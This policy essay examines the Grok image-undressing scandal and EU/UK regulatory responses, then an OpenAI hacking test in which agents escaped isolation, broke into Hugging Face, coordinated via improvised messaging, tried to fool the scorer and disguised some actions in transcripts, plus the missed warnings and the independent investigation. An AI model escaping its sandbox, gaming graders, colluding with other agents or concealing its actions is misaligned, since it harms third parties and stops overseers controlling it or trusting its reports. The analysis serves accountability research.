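In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could get Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs by typing a few words. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that users made and spread at least 23,000 sexual images of children this way. Users also targeted adults.

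A red team could have found this fault in minutes by typing what X's users typed, but xAI had few people to do it. Vergnolle cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

The EU's Digital Services Act provided another check by requiring X to assess the systemic risks of its service every year and reduce them. None of the three assessments X has published mentions Grok. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. In the assessments, X also treated protecting children mainly as a matter of checking users' ages, and classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

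On the public evidence, the required risk assessment failed because X left Grok out, so there was no result about Grok to enforce. Nobody has shown that X ignored a warning from a test. X's yearly independent audit under the same Act was another chance to notice that Grok was missing, since checking whether a risk assessment is adequate should include checking which products it covers.

Once the images were public, outsiders could measure the problem. The research group AI Forensics, for example, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. After that, the outcome depended on whether anyone would act on the evidence.

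Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. X then said it had introduced measures to deal with the problem. In a February update, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by Grok's standalone service. The Online Safety Act generally covers images from a chatbot only if users can share them with each other on the service or the chatbot finds them by searching the internet. Providers of chatbots that generate pornographic images must check users' ages, but that does not protect the person in the picture. The Act could therefore apply to an image Grok made on X but largely not to the same image made in the standalone app.

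Other laws filled part of this gap. On 3 February, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data-protection law, began investigating X and xAI, including how xAI had developed Grok. Three days later, it became a crime in Britain to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one to be made.

Ofcom also did its own testing. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, its researchers planned to examine X and Grok in February and March using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. This gave the regulator evidence that did not depend on what X reported about itself. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

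The investigation has led to one known fix. Ofcom found that some accounts could still reach pornography on X without proving the user's age, and X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. But Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) notes that the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. On 14 October, Ofcom set aside the duties specific to children's access to harmful material to concentrate on illegal content. It had not yet made even a provisional finding against X. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

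After X's repairs, Reuters found that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people even when users said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January and had not decided it when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. She sees it as a test of the whole Act. If the Commission cannot enforce the rules against plainly illegal images, she doubts that it will enforce them against disinformation or addictive design, where people disagree about what the law forbids.

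Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person, and that consent must be explicit. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

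The ban covers more than apps that advertise undressing. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), providers may not sell an AI system in the EU without adequate technical safeguards against such material, for example safe prompt design or ways to detect abuse. A general image editor like Grok's could therefore break the law if its safeguards are weak. Somebody will have to decide what "adequate" means, and red teaming would be a natural way to test whether safeguards meet that standard.

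The first days of the ban showed how hard it will be to enforce. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU. The Commission has started with large companies that help people find such apps. It demanded that Apple, Google and Meta explain how they stop the apps from spreading on their platforms, according to Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026). This is sensible because those companies are much easier to reach than the makers of an anonymous website, but removing an app from a store leaves the websites accessible in a browser.

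Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had. The ban adds to the existing rules because it applies to the maker of the AI system even if nobody posts the images on a large platform. It would also spare the Commission an argument about whether X should have mentioned Grok in a risk assessment. But the Commission will still need to gather evidence and reach a decision, which has taken more than ten months so far.

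### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. They took four private collections of code and some internal data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

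The agents were trying to cheat on the test when they attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to do. The test was partly the cause. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's trials, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes three warnings before the break-in and one after it:

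| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The activity continued in later training and tests |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in the hacking test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an internal service failed, staff found that agents had taken control of it | Staff shut the service down, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
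| 19 July | Another alert pointed to agents in the hacking test | Staff stopped the test and, on 20 July, linked it to Hugging Face |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, six days after the third warning, and remained inside until 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI's tools worked well enough to raise an alarm, and its staff had the authority to stop the tests. The incident responders did not realise that the agents were communicating, or why that mattered. After the takeover of 5 July, staff opened a security incident and revoked the agents' credentials, but OpenAI resumed hacking tests two days later.

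Several protections that OpenAI's customers get were not running. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests to measure everything the models could do. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that tell models in OpenAI's products to stay within bounds, and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. OpenAI treated the test environment as secure enough without any of these protections, which created a common-cause failure, where a single cause defeats several protections at once.

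OpenAI later tested what these protections would have done. With the instructions and software from its coding product, models tried to break into systems less than 1% as often. In the runs OpenAI checked, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also believes its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

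These results are encouraging, but OpenAI calls some of them preliminary, and it knew what it was looking for. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody did on 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This change may prevent more harm than a better alarm would. Unlike a monitor, which can watch a test without interfering in it, the filters would have blocked the abilities OpenAI wanted to measure.

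### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI also invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined to help the group.

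OpenAI wrote that the agents were looking for solutions to the test online. METR's investigators corrected this account, concluding that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring program. The difference matters because hiding the answers could deal with the first problem but would do little about the second.

The two reports also seem to differ on whether the agents falsified records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which agents had disguised some of their actions. All the examples it saw were small trials. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two organisations may be referring to different records, but an investigator who relies on transcripts needs to know which account is right.

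OpenAI let the investigators examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warning and the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, none of which covered how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its response and planned repairs were adequate. An outside reader therefore has only OpenAI's word for most of the timeline of missed warnings.

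OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty. METR stated that, apart from the removals it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The investigators could not question the research model that had led the attack. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI to analyse the transcripts. They did most of this analysis with AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

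They also had little time. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then brought them back twice, for six days in total. On the last visit, OpenAI gave them a much fuller set of transcripts, and they discovered that they had misunderstood a name that appeared throughout the agents' messages. They had thought it referred to a stage of a project, but it belonged to an agent coordinating hundreds of others.

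METR's staff also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They wrote that this had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

Shortly before this investigation began, METR called for independent inquiries into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wanted investigators to be able to search training data for similar behaviour, and suggested removing parts of the data to see which ones caused it. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything about the incident.

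Critics complained that EU legislators had learned of the break-in from a company blog. OpenAI published its first account on 21 July, two days after the alert that led to the discovery, so even a 72-hour reporting deadline would not have informed legislators much sooner. A deadline could have helped if it had covered the takeover of OpenAI's internal service on 5 July, because a regulator would then have heard about it by 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But lawyers still dispute whether EU law covers such events, and the AI Office could not yet enforce its rules in July.

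### Where the gaps lay

| | Scope | Evidence | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | The city tested the model for several kinds of bias but corrected only one | Early tests were falsely reassuring, and the pilot showed the problem | The city stopped its own model |
| Grok | X left Grok out of its risk assessments, and British law leaves out much of what the standalone app does | Plenty, but only after people had been harmed | Neither Ofcom nor the Commission has reached a decision |
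| Hugging Face | OpenAI's product safeguards did not cover its internal tests | Three warnings, whose meaning staff missed | Staff could have stopped the tests but let them continue |

Amsterdam's main gap was in its evidence. The city looked for the right kind of harm and was willing to act, but its tests on old applications did not predict what the model would do with new ones, and a stricter law would not have changed that. The gap for Grok was first in scope and then in enforcement. The fault was easy to find, so better testing methods would have made little difference unless someone had required X to use them on Grok and act on the results.

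The Hugging Face case is harder to classify. Amsterdam succeeded by combining evidence with authority. OpenAI had both, yet it stopped the tests only after the damage. One difference is that Amsterdam had decided in advance what would count as success. It wanted fewer investigations, more faulty applications found and no bias against vulnerable groups, so the decision was clear from the pilot's figures. OpenAI's on-call staff had an alert but no agreed rule on when strange behaviour by a model should end a test.

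The speed of the response also matters differently in each case. Amsterdam stopped its model less than six months after the pilot began, which was quick for a public body but slow for anyone under investigation. OpenAI stopped its tests eight weeks after the first warning, the fastest response of the three. That was still much too slow, because the agents took less than 13 hours to go from their first foothold in Hugging Face's systems to controlling several parts of them. Ofcom's investigation has lasted almost eleven months. Ofcom must give X a fair chance to respond, but anyone with the app could make a new image in seconds.

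Three cases cannot show how often checks work, because prevented harms rarely lead to a public report. If 100 image editors had Grok's fault and red teams found and fixed it in 95 before release, the public would hear only about the other five and might conclude that red teaming never works. Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI's staff probably dealt with many alerts that summer that led to nothing and that nobody has reported on.

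The public record also makes organisations look better when they do not check for problems. Journalists could describe the bias in Amsterdam's model in detail because the city had measured it and agreed to share the results, while France's social security agency had no bias audit to share.
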